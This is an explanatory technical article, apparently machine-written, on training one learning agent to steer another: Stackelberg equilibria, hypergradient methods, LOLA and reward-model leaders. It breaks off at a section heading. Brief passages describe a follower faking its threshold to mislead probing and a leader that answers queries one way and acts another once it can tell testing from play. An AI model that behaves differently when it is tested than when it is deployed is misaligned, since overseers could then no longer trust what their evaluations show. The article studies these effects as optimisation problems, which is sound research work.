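# Training one learning agent to control another: Stackelberg learning, opponent shaping and configurable environments

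## What it means for one learner to lead another

In a leader-follower problem, one agent chooses its behaviour taking into account that a second agent will respond to it. The idea comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a market in which one firm sets its output before its rival does and profits from moving first. In the machine-learning version, both agents are learning programs. The *leader* is trained to obtain a good outcome, for itself or its designer, through the follower's response. The *follower* may respond by solving its own problem outright, by learning step by step, or by adapting within a single run while its trained parameters stay fixed.

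Sometimes one designer owns both programs. A company that trains a language model against a reward model, a second network that scores the answers, usually built both. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes this as a leader-follower game in which the designer who picks the reward model leads, and the program that optimises the language model against it follows. An owner of both programs can read the follower's reward, reset the follower and retrain it. In other cases the follower has goals of its own that the leader cannot change. Security patrols are the standard example. A defender commits to a randomised schedule, and an attacker watches before choosing a target. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) recounts how models of this kind have supported decisions at Los Angeles airport, in air-marshal scheduling and in anti-poaching patrols.

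### One agent, then several

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to more reward. At each step the agent is in a *state*, takes an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) specifies the whole problem by giving the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, the rewards, the discount factor and the starting point. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

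Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a slippery corridor of three cells. A step left or right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the rightmost cell gives a reward of 1, with no rewards after that, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to go right, so the value V of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives 0.976. The left cell, one step further away, has a value of 0.857.

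Larger problems do not allow this kind of solution by hand, and a common substitute is the *policy gradient*. The policy is now a neural network with parameters θ, and J(θ) is its expected return. The gradient of J is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ ∇ log π(a | s; θ) · G ],

where the sum runs over the steps of a trial, π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken, and G is the discounted return from that step on. In practice the program runs its policy, records what happened, and shifts probability towards actions that high returns followed. It needs samples of experience and no knowledge of the transition probabilities.

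In a *Markov game*, several agents share the same set of states, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on what all of them do. An agent that treats the others as part of its environment and runs a single-agent algorithm is a *naive learner*. According to Garrido-Merchán, this approach is sound as long as the others hold their policies fixed, because the agent then faces an MDP. When the others learn too, the agent no longer faces one, because the transition probabilities it is adapting to keep changing.

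An agent's *best response* is the policy that maximises its own return given what the other agents do. Agents are in a *Nash equilibrium* when each is best-responding to the rest, so none can gain by changing its policy alone. Neither definition specifies which agent moves first.

### What commitment is worth

Suppose the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first. The game goes back to Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, and *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (2021) uses it in this form.

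| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at once, the leader gets more from Up than from Down in either column. The follower can work this out, so it plays Left. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (Up, Left), where the leader gets 2.

*Commitment* means that the leader fixes a strategy which the follower can observe before responding. If the leader commits to Down, the follower earns 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so it plays Right and the leader earns 3. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that announcing Down without commitment would achieve nothing, because the leader would switch back to Up to earn one unit more whatever the follower did, and the follower would anticipate this and play Left.

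The leader can do better still by committing to a lottery. Let p be the probability of Up. The follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it goes Right as long as p is below one half, and the leader earns 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. Above one half the follower goes Left and the leader earns 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. The leader's payoff therefore climbs from 3 towards 3.5, falls to 1.5 just past one half, and climbs again to 2 at p = 1. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.5 or 1.5 depending on a choice that costs the follower nothing. (The follower must see the odds but not the draw. If it saw the draw, the leader would be back to committing to Up or Down and could not beat 3.)

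Garrido-Merchán, who works through the same game, claims that a leader restricted to deterministic policies gains nothing from commitment. But committing to Down alone gains the leader 1 of the 1.5 that commitment adds to the simultaneous payoff.

A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the leader's best commitment, given that the follower best-responds to it. The leader maximises L(x, y) over its own strategies x, where y must be a best response to x under the follower's payoff F(x, y). The "strong" version assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the "weak" version assumes that it breaks them against the leader. In the weak version, this game has no best commitment, only lotteries whose payoff to the leader approaches 3.5 without reaching it. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proved that a leader able to commit to lotteries does at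 least as well as in Nash equilibrium. Commitment gives no advantage in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because the best lottery to commit to is also the Nash strategy.

Bulinski and colleagues show that ties like the one at one half are typical. Suppose the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Then, with probability one, the best commitment (ties going to the leader) is unique, and it is either a single action or a lottery at which the follower has another best response that is worse for the leader. In this game, that other response lowers the leader's payoff by 2. The leader can guard against it by choosing p below one half. At p = 0.4 the leader earns 3.4, and the follower now loses 0.2 by going Left. More generally, if the follower tolerates losses of up to ε, the leader has to keep 1 − 2p above ε,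 which lowers the leader's payoff by only about ε/2. To do this, the leader must know the value of p at which the follower is indifferent.

Work on AI systems often assumes away ties between the follower's best responses. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to make AI systems act on human intentions, formulates the leader's problem with one selected best response from the follower. Someone who owns both programs may be able to select that response, but a defender cannot.

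### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research on learners that influence other learners uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When the game is played once, defecting is the best response to either choice. In the *iterated* version, the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds.

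*Tit-for-tat* is a rule for the iterated game that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If the leader commits to this rule and the discount factor is 0.9, a follower that always cooperates gets a return of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. A follower that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a return of 14, and one that alternates between defection and cooperation gets about 26. Cooperation is therefore the best response, and the leader also gets 30, whereas it would have got 10 under permanent mutual defection. This result requires a patient enough follower, because with these payoffs alternating beats cooperating when the discount factor is below two thirds.

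Two naive learners do not usually find this arrangement. The simplest policies ignore the past and cooperate with fixed probabilities x and y. The first player's expected payoff per round is then 3xy + 5(1 − x)y + (1 − x)(1 − y), and its derivative with respect to x is −(1 + y), which is negative for every y. The game is symmetric, so each learner's gradient always points towards less cooperation, and both learners reduce it until neither cooperates. At x = 0.5 and y = 0.25 the first player earns 1.375. Lowering x to 0.4 would raise that to 1.5 if y stayed at 0.25. But if the second player lowers y to 0.15 at the same time, the first player earns only 1.14. The second player's payoff also falls, from 2.625 to 2.39.

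Policies with memory could in principle escape mutual defection, since tit-for-tat is among them. But at the start of training, neither policy reacts to the other's moves, so cooperating lowers a player's immediate reward without any later benefit. Both players therefore drift towards defection before reciprocity can develop. Becoming a tit-for-tat player is beneficial because of what the other player will learn from it, and a naive learner's gradient has no term for that effect. LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), a method from 2018, adds this term to the gradient.

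### What a leader can change

In the corridor example, suppose a leader wants the follower to stay in the left cell. The leader could share the corridor and stand in the follower's way. A leader that chooses its actions in a shared game for their effect on what the other players learn is doing *opponent shaping* and is called a *shaper*. The leader could instead change the corridor itself, for example by reducing the chance that a rightward step succeeds from 0.8 to zero. A *configurable MDP* is an MDP whose transition probabilities can be partly set by a leader or by the agent itself.

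A third option is for the leader to add a *steering reward* to the follower's own reward. In the corridor, a steering reward of slightly under 0.09 for each step that ends in the left cell is enough to make staying there worth more than heading for the prize, but the leader must keep giving it for as long as it wants the follower to stay. Lastly, the leader could give the follower a subgoal, "be in the left cell", and reward it for getting there. This requires a follower built to accept subgoals, so in practice one designer owns both agents.

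Game theory also studies leaders that control only what the follower sees. In an example Garrido-Merchán works through, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. A prosecutor who commits in advance to an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones obtains convictions in 60 per cent of cases, even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

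Levers also differ in how deeply they change the follower. If a follower in the iterated dilemma already plays tit-for-tat, a leader that begins to cooperate gets cooperation back one round later, and only the follower's behaviour has changed. If a habitual defector learns to cooperate over thousands of rounds against a tit-for-tat leader, its policy has changed, and it will carry that policy to its next partner, at least until further learning changes it. Exploiting a cooperator would still earn it 5, because the reward it is learning to maximise changes only if someone rewrites the payoffs, for instance by cutting that 5 to 2.

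Steering rewards fall between these cases. When a designer owns the follower and trains it on the sum of its original reward and the steering reward, the steering reward is part of the follower's goal during training. Whether the trained policy still pursues that goal in new situations is a separate empirical question. A follower with its own goals keeps them while it collects the steering rewards, so it has no reason to continue the steered behavior once those rewards stop.

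### What a leader knows

With a *white-box* follower, the leader can inspect the follower's reward, policy or learning rule. In the Up/Down game, it can calculate the threshold of one half from the follower's payoffs. With a *black-box* follower, the leader sees only behaviour and has to find the threshold by trying values of p. If the follower best-responds honestly to each trial, every trial can halve the range of possible thresholds, and ten trials locate the threshold to within a thousandth. But a follower that understood the purpose of the trials would do well to fake a lower threshold, because it earns 1 − p when it goes Right.

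In between, the leader may have a set of candidate models. For example, the follower may be either the one in the table or one whose threshold is 0.3. Committing just below 0.3 yields about 3.3 in either case. Committing just below one half yields about 3.5 if the follower is the one in the table and 1.5 if it is the other, so the second commitment has the higher expected payoff only if the leader is more than 90 per cent sure of the first model. The leader may instead have no model, only a guarantee about the follower, for example that it is a *no-regret learner*, whose long-run average payoff is at least that of the best fixed action in hindsight.

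### Rules, search and gradients

Some leaders are not trained. Tit-for-tat, for example, is a hand-written rule. For small games with known payoffs, a solver can compute the best commitment exactly. Conitzer describes a method that finds, for each of the follower's actions, the leader's best lottery among those to which that action is a best response, then keeps the best of the results. In the Up/Down game, the best lottery that induces Left gives the leader 2, and the best that induces Right gives 3.5. A leader can also search by trying many strategies, letting the follower respond to each, and keeping those with high payoffs. Search needs no derivatives, but if the follower is a neural network, each trial may require an entire training run.

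Gradient-based training repeatedly estimates how the leader's payoff changes with its parameters and moves them a small step in the direction that increases it. This makes leaders with very many parameters practical, but the method can miss a sudden drop in payoff, as the Up/Down game shows. The leader's payoff in that game has a slope of +1 on both sides of p = 1/2, but drops at that threshold because the follower changes its reply. An exact best-responder does not change its reply any earlier, so the slope before the threshold does not reflect the drop. A leader that starts at p = 0.3 and follows the slope therefore passes the threshold and finishes at p = 1 with a payoff of 2, the same as it would have had without commitment.

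When the follower's reply changes smoothly with p, the leader's gradient can account for that change. Let the follower go Right with probability r = 1/(1 + e^(−10(1 − 2p))), which is close to 1 for small p and falls towards 0 as p passes one half. The leader's payoff becomes 1 + p + 2r, and its derivative with respect to p is 1 − 40r(1 − r). The 1 is the direct effect of playing Up more often, and −40r(1 − r) is the effect of the follower's changing reply. A gradient that includes both is a *hypergradient*. A leader that follows it from any starting p below about 0.68 settles near p = 0.32 and earns 3.27. Without the second term, the leader again goes to p = 1.

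*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) assumes this smoothness, with continuous strategies and payoffs that are at least twice differentiable. It also requires the leader to learn more slowly than the follower, because the leader updates as if the follower had already fully adapted to the leader's last move.

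## Stackelberg learning: the gradient through the follower's best response

In the smoothed Up/Down game, the follower's reply had a formula, so the leader could calculate how the reply would change. A trained follower's reply seldom has a formula, but the leader can still find its rate of change from the follower's optimality condition.

Let the leader choose x to maximise L(x, y), let the follower choose y to maximise F(x, y), and let r(x) be the follower's best response. No small change in y can raise F at a best response, so

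F_y(x, r(x)) = 0,

where a subscript denotes a partial derivative. The equation holds at every x, so its left side stays at zero as x changes. Differentiating it with respect to x gives F_yx + F_yy r′(x) = 0, and therefore

r′(x) = −F_yx / F_yy.

This is the implicit function theorem applied to the follower, and it requires F_yy to be non-zero. The leader's total derivative is then

dL/dx = L_x + L_y r′(x) = L_x − L_y F_yx / F_yy.

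L_x is the direct effect of changing x. The rest is the *influence term*, the leader's gain or loss from the change in the follower's response.

Suppose the leader chooses x to maximise −x² + 2y and the follower chooses y to maximise −(y − x)². The follower's best response is y = x, and the formula gives the same slope, r′ = 1, because F_yx = 2 and F_yy = −2. A leader that ignores this response follows L_x = −2x and stops at x = 0, where the follower also plays 0 and the leader's payoff is 0. The total derivative is −2x + 2, so a leader that follows it stops at x = 1. The follower then plays 1, and the leader's payoff is −1 + 2 = 1.

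If x and y are the parameters of neural networks, F_yy is a matrix of second derivatives, the *Hessian*, and dividing by it means solving a system of linear equations. A follower with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Programs avoid writing it out by working with products of the Hessian and single vectors, but this is still costly. (LOLA, which looks only one learning step ahead, avoids the problem by putting the follower's step size in place of −1/F_yy.)

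In a zero-sum game, L = −F, so L_y = −F_y, which is zero once the follower has fully responded. The influence term is then zero, so a leader that waits for the follower's full response can ignore it.

### Convergence, and why the follower must be faster

Fiez and colleagues proved convergence results for two kinds of follower. In the simpler case, the follower plays its exact best response at every step, and the leader updates with noisy but unbiased estimates of the total derivative, using step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. If F_yy is invertible everywhere and the derivatives do not change too abruptly, the leader converges to a local Stackelberg solution with probability one. At such a solution, no small change in x improves the leader's payoff, though a large one might.

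Their other follower takes its own gradient steps. For this follower, the proofs also assume that it would reach r(x) from any starting point if x stayed fixed. In zero-sum games, the leader and follower can stably settle only at local Stackelberg equilibria. In other games, they can also settle at other points or circle without settling. For those games, Fiez and colleagues bound the probability that a run ends near a stable Stackelberg equilibrium, but only for runs that start close enough to one.

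They also tested the leader's update on generative adversarial networks, where a generator network produces samples and a discriminator network is trained to tell them from real data. When each network followed its own gradient, training could cycle. Making the generator the leader and updating it with the total derivative removed the cycling.

The proofs for a learning follower require the leader to learn more slowly, with a step size that becomes negligible compared with the follower's. The quadratic example cannot show what goes wrong otherwise, because its total derivative does not depend on y. Suppose instead that the leader's payoff is x² − 2y² and the follower is unchanged. The follower's best response is to copy x, so the leader in effect faces −x² and should choose 0. The leader's total derivative is 2x − 4y. At x = 1, this is −2 if the follower has caught up, so the leader moves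 towards 0. If the follower has only reached y = 0.2, the derivative is +1.2 and the leader moves away from 0. With small steps, the pair settles at 0 when the follower has the higher learning rate and spirals outwards when the leader does.

A leader can always slow its learning, but to know by how much, it needs some idea of how fast the follower learns, and this may be hidden if the follower belongs to someone else.

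### Ties and several equilibria

The implicit gradient describes how one response shifts as x changes, but it cannot describe a jump between responses, such as the one at p = 1/2 in the original Up/Down game. Several followers make the problem harder, because they respond to each other as well as to the leader, and there may be many equilibria among them for the same leader strategy.

In *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) first treat the case of a single equilibrium. Each follower's optimality conditions must hold at that equilibrium, including those for any constraints on its actions. Differentiating all these conditions together gives one linear system, whose solution is the rate at which the equilibrium changes with the leader's strategy.

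When the followers' game has several equilibria, many earlier methods assumed either that the followers would settle on the best one for the leader or that they would settle on the worst. Wang and colleagues show that both assumptions can fail badly when the followers choose at random. In their example, with numbers substituted for their symbols, the leader has three strategies, each followed by one of three equally likely equilibria. The leader's payoff is 30, 0 or −30 under Strategy 1, always 0 under Strategy 2, and 29, 29 or −1 under Strategy 3. An optimistic leader picks Strategy 1 for the chance of 30, and a pessimistic leader picks Strategy 2 to avoid any loss. Both choices average 0, while Strategy 3 averages 19.

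Their own method lets the followers settle, takes whichever equilibrium they reach, and differentiates through it. For the average of these gradients to be correct, the leader must also count any change in how likely each equilibrium is. Let p(y, x) be the probability density of equilibrium y under leader strategy x. Wang and colleagues define an *equilibrium flow* v by

∂p/∂x = −∇_y · (p v),

the equation for a fluid that moves without gaining or losing mass. The expectation of L_x + L_y v is then the correct gradient. With a single equilibrium, v is just r′(x).

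This leader earned more than leaders trained by existing methods in tests on subsidies in matrix games, coordinating several security teams, and cyber insurance. The existing methods often broke the budget constraint. The leader needs the followers' payoff functions, and the flow has to be smooth. If a small change in x shifts probability from one isolated equilibrium to another, no probability flows between them and the equation has no solution, so an exact tie is still as much of an obstacle.

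### Followers that solve a Markov decision process

A follower in a Markov decision process responds with a whole policy. The best policy usually takes one action in each state with certainty, and it switches abruptly when the leader's settings cross a threshold. *Entropy regularisation* smooths the switch by paying the follower a bonus λH at each step on top of its reward. H is the entropy of its action probabilities in the current state, which is zero for a certain choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. The follower then has exactly one optimal policy,

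π*(a | s) ∝ exp(Q_F(s, a) / λ),

where Q_F(s, a) is the return, bonuses included, that the follower expects if it takes action a in state s and follows π* afterwards. The smooth reply in the Up/Down game was a policy of this kind with λ = 0.1.

This form makes the Hessian unnecessary, because differentiating an exponential is easy. Let x now stand for the leader's settings, which may affect the rewards and the transition probabilities P. For a leader that maximises its own discounted return J_L, the hypergradient in the form given by Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, is

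∇J_L(x) = E[ Σ γ^t ( ∇r_L(s_t, a_t) + V_L(s_t) ∇log P(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) + (1/λ) B_L(s_t, a_t) ∇Q_F(s_t, a_t) ) ],

where every gradient is with respect to x, and r_L and V_L are the leader's reward and value. The parts with ∇r_L and ∇log P are the direct effects, on what the leader earns in each state and on which states come up. The part with 1/λ is the influence term. B_L(s, a), which Kudo and colleagues name the "Benefit", is how much better action a is for the leader than the follower's average action in that state. A change in x therefore helps the leader through the follower if it makes the follower value beneficial actions more.

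We can check this with the Up/Down game. Right is worth 2 more to the leader than Left, so if the follower goes Right with probability r, the Benefit is 2(1 − r) for Right and −2r for Left. Raising p lowers the follower's payoff from Right at rate 1 and raises its payoff from Left at the same rate. The average of B_L ∇Q_F is then −4r(1 − r). Dividing by λ = 0.1 gives −40r(1 − r), the same term as in the direct calculation.

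The leader's gradient depends strongly on λ. With λ = 0.1, the influence term at p = 0.3 is about −0.7, so the leader slows down well before the threshold at one half. With λ = 0.01, the term is practically zero at p = 0.3 and reaches −100 at the threshold. The leader must then take very small steps to avoid jumping over the narrow band in which the term is noticeable, and the factor 1/λ multiplies any error in its estimates by 100. A large λ makes the gradient gentler by making the follower act more randomly, but a leader trained against a random follower may do badly against one that maximises its reward. If someone else owns the follower, λ is part of the leader's model of it and could be wrong.

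### What PARL, HPGD and BC-HG must know

PARL (Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) makes a reward model the leader and the policy trained on that reward the follower. It differentiates through the follower's training problem, so the leader needs full white-box access to the follower, including its parameters and the second derivatives of its objective (the Hessian). Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that this Hessian is impractical to obtain for a language model.

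HPGD (hyper policy gradient descent) needs less. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, use the exponential form of the follower's policy and estimate the hypergradient from samples of its behaviour. The follower may use any learning algorithm that brings it close enough to its optimum. The leader must know λ and how its settings change the follower's rewards and the transition probabilities. If the settings affect the transitions, it also needs estimates of the follower's value in each state. (If the leader only adds payments, the follower's own reward drops out of ∇Q_F.)

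Thoma and colleagues proved that HPGD converges to a point where the hypergradient is zero. If the follower's error and the leader's step size both shrink as 1/√T over T updates, the expected squared size of the hypergradient shrinks at the same rate. The proof does not rule out convergence to a poor local optimum.

Their main experiment tested for this danger. The follower walks through a grid of four rooms to one of two goals, each equally likely, and receives a reward of 1 on arrival. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 2/3 and in a random direction otherwise. The leader receives a reward of 1 when the follower passes through a marked cell. It can place penalties on cells to divert the follower, but these reduce its own reward. One goal needs only small penalties, because the shortest route to it already runs through the room with the marked cell. For the other goal, the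 leader has to close off a corridor completely, so the penalties reduce its reward long before they bring any gain.

Thoma and colleagues compared HPGD with adaptive model design (AMD), which computes the hypergradient exactly from full knowledge of the follower's decision process, and with a derivative-free search. At λ = 0.001 and the lowest weight on penalties, HPGD scored 0.91, AMD 0.58 and the search 0.59. The noise in HPGD's estimates carried it out of the local optimum after about 5,000 updates, and it closed the corridor. However, they chose this setting to show the escape. Over all nine combinations of λ and penalty weight, HPGD was clearly ahead in two, AMD was best or joint best in five, and the other two were roughly level. In a second experiment, on setting taxes, HPGD improved faster than the search and ended about level with it. The results support HPGD mainly as a way to get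 comparable performance without knowing the follower's whole decision process.

A leader that also controls the follower's training can save much of the computation. Thoma and colleagues stop the follower's learning at a random point, usually early, and give the rare long runs extra weight so that the average gradient stays the same. If the follower's squared error must be at most 2^(−K), the number of learning steps per leader update grows as K² instead of K · 2^K. For K = 10, ignoring constants, that is 100 steps instead of 10,240. However, the gradient is noisier, with variance that grows in proportion to K.

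BC-HG (Boltzmann covariance hypergradient), the method of Kudo and colleagues, computes the same hypergradient as HPGD from samples that are easier to obtain. HPGD's influence term contains the difference between the follower's ∇Q_F for the action taken and the average of ∇Q_F over all actions in the same state. Estimating that difference requires samples of several follower actions from the same state, which are rare when there are many states. The influence term depends on the covariance between ∇Q_F and the leader's own value as the follower's action varies. This covariance is the same whichever of the two quantities has its average subtracted, so BC-HG does this for the leader's value, which is a single number, rather than for ∇Q_F, which has an entry for every parameter of the leader.

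Kudo and colleagues call their setting "decentralized" because the leader cannot intervene in the follower's training. But BC-HG assumes that the leader has access to the follower's trained policy and value function, though they suggest that a leader could estimate both from observed behaviour.

A repeat of the Four-Rooms experiment used 104 states and a batch size of only 100, with results averaged over ten random seeds. BC-HG did better than all the alternatives at each of three values of λ. Versions of HPGD that could not restart the follower in a chosen state got worse as λ fell, because the follower varied its actions less. At λ = 0.001, these versions got stuck at the solution with no penalties, as did a leader that ignored the influence term.

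In a simulated building, the leader set insulation and airflow for four zones, eight parameters in all, while a standard controller ran the heating and cooling. Both players benefited from stable temperatures, so even the leader without the influence term improved steadily. BC-HG improved more in fewer updates. HPGD, which had to learn a separate gradient estimate for each of the eight parameters, improved slowly or got worse under some settings.

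A small Markov game shows most clearly what the influence term adds. From a starting state, the follower can go to state A, which gives the leader a reward of 1, or to state B, which gives the leader nothing. When the follower is at A, the leader either lets it move on, which gives the follower 2, or sends it back, which loses the follower 1. The leader earns most by sending the follower back as often as it can while the follower still chooses A. BC-HG learned to let the follower through 53 per cent of the time, and the follower nearly always chose A. The leaders without the influence term let it through only about 40 per cent of the time, and the follower then chose B in more than half of its visits to the start. These leaders went past the threshold at which the follower switches to B, as the leader in the Up/Down game does when it follows only the direct slope.

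### Training the leader by ordinary reinforcement learning

A designer can avoid calculating an influence term by arranging the leader's training so that ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for the leader's effect on the follower. Brero and colleagues (2021, 2022) did this with the *Stackelberg POMDP*. In a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), the agent sees only part of the state. Here the hidden part is what the follower has learned so far. Each of the leader's training episodes contains the follower's entire learning process, followed by a game against the trained follower. The leader receives rewards only in that game.

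*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) extends the construction to any follower that can learn the leader's policy only by presenting it with situations and observing its actions. The episode begins with these queries, for which the leader gets no reward, and ends with the actual game. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the follower can query the leader's action in the first round, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects. If the leader responds with cooperate, cooperate and defect, its policy is tit-for-tat. The follower then cooperates, the leader gets a high return, and the policy gradient makes all three responses more likely.

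Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved that ordinary reinforcement learning can fail to find the leader's best policy if the follower best-responds immediately, without visible queries. A follower that already knows it faces tit-for-tat never defects, so the leader never retaliates during training and receives no signal that its threat is worth keeping. If random exploration produces a defection, the rewards at that point can reinforce the wrong response. When the queries are part of the episode, the threat is an action that the leader takes and that earns a return later.

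The construction also depends on the leader behaving the same way during the queries and the game. When Gerstgrasser and Parkes added a step counter to the leader's observations, learning failed. A counter lets the leader tell the queries from the game, so it can answer one way and act another, and its answers no longer commit it to anything. If each situation comes up only once in the queries, the answer shows a single action sampled from a randomised policy, not the probability of each action, so this set-up suits leaders that act deterministically.

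To avoid retraining the follower after every leader update, Gerstgrasser and Parkes first trained one follower against many randomly chosen leaders, with the leader's answers as an extra input. The follower then adapted to each new leader within an episode without changing its parameters. On twelve iterated matrix games of ten rounds each, a leader trained against this follower matched the best earlier results after about 50,000 steps, including those used to train the follower. A leader whose follower relearned from scratch, as in the work of Brero and colleagues, needed at least 500,000 steps and was still far from the optimum in most of the harder games after two million. Jan Balaguer and colleagues had reported similar final scores in 2022 after 1.28 billion steps, but they published no learning curves, so their leader may have reached those scores much earlier.

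The same approach worked in a two-player version of the Atari game *Space Invaders*. One player receives all the bullets and earns 0.1 for each alien it shoots. The other earns 1 per alien but has to buy its bullets from the first. Whichever player was the leader took nearly all the gains from trade. As leader, the seller learned to charge just below what a bullet was worth to the buyer, and the buyer learned to refuse any price much above what a bullet was worth to the seller.

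This leader doesn't need derivatives of the follower's objective, but its designer must be able to train the follower in advance against thousands of different leaders. That requires either owning the follower or having an accurate enough simulation of it.

### When one designer owns both learners

Some of the most active uses of Stackelberg learning are inside a single training system. In *Stackelberg actor-critic*, the two players are parts of one reinforcement-learning agent. The actor is the agent's policy, and the critic is a network that guides the actor by estimating returns. Normally each follows its own gradient. When the actor is the leader, its update also accounts for how the critic's estimates will change in response. These experiments, like the work on language models that follows, test whether the optimisation works. They provide little evidence about controlling an independent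 agent, because the follower has no purpose other than the one its designer gave it.

In the reward-shaping work of Wang and colleagues, the leader chooses the reward, and the follower, a language model, maximises that reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far its answers have moved from those of the original model. Suppose the original model gives a politically slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2 respectively. If β = 1 and the leader uses the user's values as the reward, the trained model still gives the slanted answer 77 per cent of the time, and the user's average utility is 1.23. If the leader instead exaggerates the user's preference with rewards of 0 and 3, the slanted answer falls to 31 per cent and the average utility rises to 1.69.

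Without a limit on the exaggeration, the leader would push the reward for the better answer towards infinity, and the model would probably produce degenerate text that the reward model favours. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict rewards to the range from 0 to B. They prove that the best reward is B for answers whose utility is above a threshold and 0 for answers below it, where the threshold equals the average utility that the resulting model delivers. This follows from the influence term, because raising an answer's reward helps the user if the answer is better than the model's current average and harms the user if it is worse, so each reward goes to one end of the range. In the political example with B = 3, the threshold is 1.69 and the optimal rewards are 0 and 3.

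This solution takes no hypergradient steps. The leader samples answers from the original model, ten per prompt in the experiments, and finds the threshold by repeatedly halving an interval. Wang and colleagues applied a softened version to two methods that steer a language model while it generates text, using models with eight billion parameters. The average reward rose in every setting tested, for example from 3.26 to 3.40 and from 3.10 to 3.37 on one dataset. GPT-4 rated the new answers at least as good as those of the unmodified methods in 67 per cent of comparisons on average. That figure includes ties, so two equally good methods would also score above 50 per cent.

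Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use two language models to look for mistakes in preference models, which score answers. The leader answers a prompt. The follower sees the answer and tries to write an alternative that makes five separately trained preference models disagree as much as possible about which answer is better. The leader tries to keep the disagreement low. Because the game is zero-sum, the leader needs no influence term, and its update treats the current follower as fixed. Formenti and colleagues prove convergence for small, exactly represented policies, provided the follower learns faster than the leader. With real language models, training often became unstable until they introduced the follower's speed advantage gradually.

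Disagreement was a useful but imperfect sign of error. The five models' joint verdict was wrong on 24 per cent of all comparisons, and on 41 per cent of those in the top tenth for disagreement. Formenti and colleagues set a threshold that flagged the 10 per cent of the untrained pair's comparisons with the most disagreement. The same threshold flagged 34 per cent of the trained pair's comparisons. Comparisons that were both flagged and wrong made up 9.6 per cent of the trained pair's total and 4.4 per cent of the untrained pair's.

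Training made errors easier to find, but the trained pair produced fewer of them overall. Of its comparisons, 19 per cent fooled the preference models, against 34 per cent for the untrained pair. Another language model judged what counted as an error, with no human annotators involved. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether retraining on these errors makes the preference models more reliable.

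## Opponent shaping through one learning step

A Stackelberg leader differentiates through a follower that has finished learning. If the follower learns by gradient steps, it is easier for the leader to differentiate through only the follower's next step, which has an explicit formula. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses this formula in its method, LOLA. A LOLA leader maximises the return it will get after the follower's next update, and its gradient includes the effect of its own policy on that update.

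### Deriving the update

A naive follower with parameters y and step size η moves from y to y + ηF_y(x, y). The leader therefore maximises L(x, y + ηF_y(x, y)) instead of L(x, y). For a small step, this is approximately

L(x, y) + η L_y F_y,

and its derivative with respect to x is

L_x + η L_y F_yx + η L_xy F_y.

L_x is the naive gradient. LOLA's influence term is η L_y F_yx, where F_yx is the leader's effect on the follower's learning direction and L_y is the value to the leader of a change in the follower. The last term corrects the leader's own gradient for the follower's next step, taking that step as given. Foerster and colleagues omitted this correction to focus on the shaping.

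In the earlier example, the leader has payoff −x² + 2y and the follower has payoff −(y − x)². Here L_y = 2, F_yx = 2 and L_xy = 0, so the leader's gradient is −2x + 4η and the leader settles at x = 2η. With η = 0.1, it settles at x = 0.2. The follower keeps learning until it also reaches y = 0.2, and the leader earns −0.04 + 0.4 = 0.36. With η = 0.5, a single step takes the follower from any starting point to its full best response, y = x. The leader then settles at x = 1 and earns 1, as a Stackelberg leader does. LOLA thus uses a truncated Stackelberg gradient. At η = 0.1, the leader accounts for only a fifth of the follower's eventual response to its choice.

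The η in the leader's formula, the *look-ahead rate*, is the step size the leader assumes for the follower, which can differ from the true one. In this example, a leader that assumes η = 0.5 ends at x = 1 even if the follower takes steps of 0.1, because the follower still eventually reaches y = x. A leader that assumes η = 1 overshoots to x = 2 and earns 0, no more than a leader that ignores the follower.

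### How the influence term produces reciprocity

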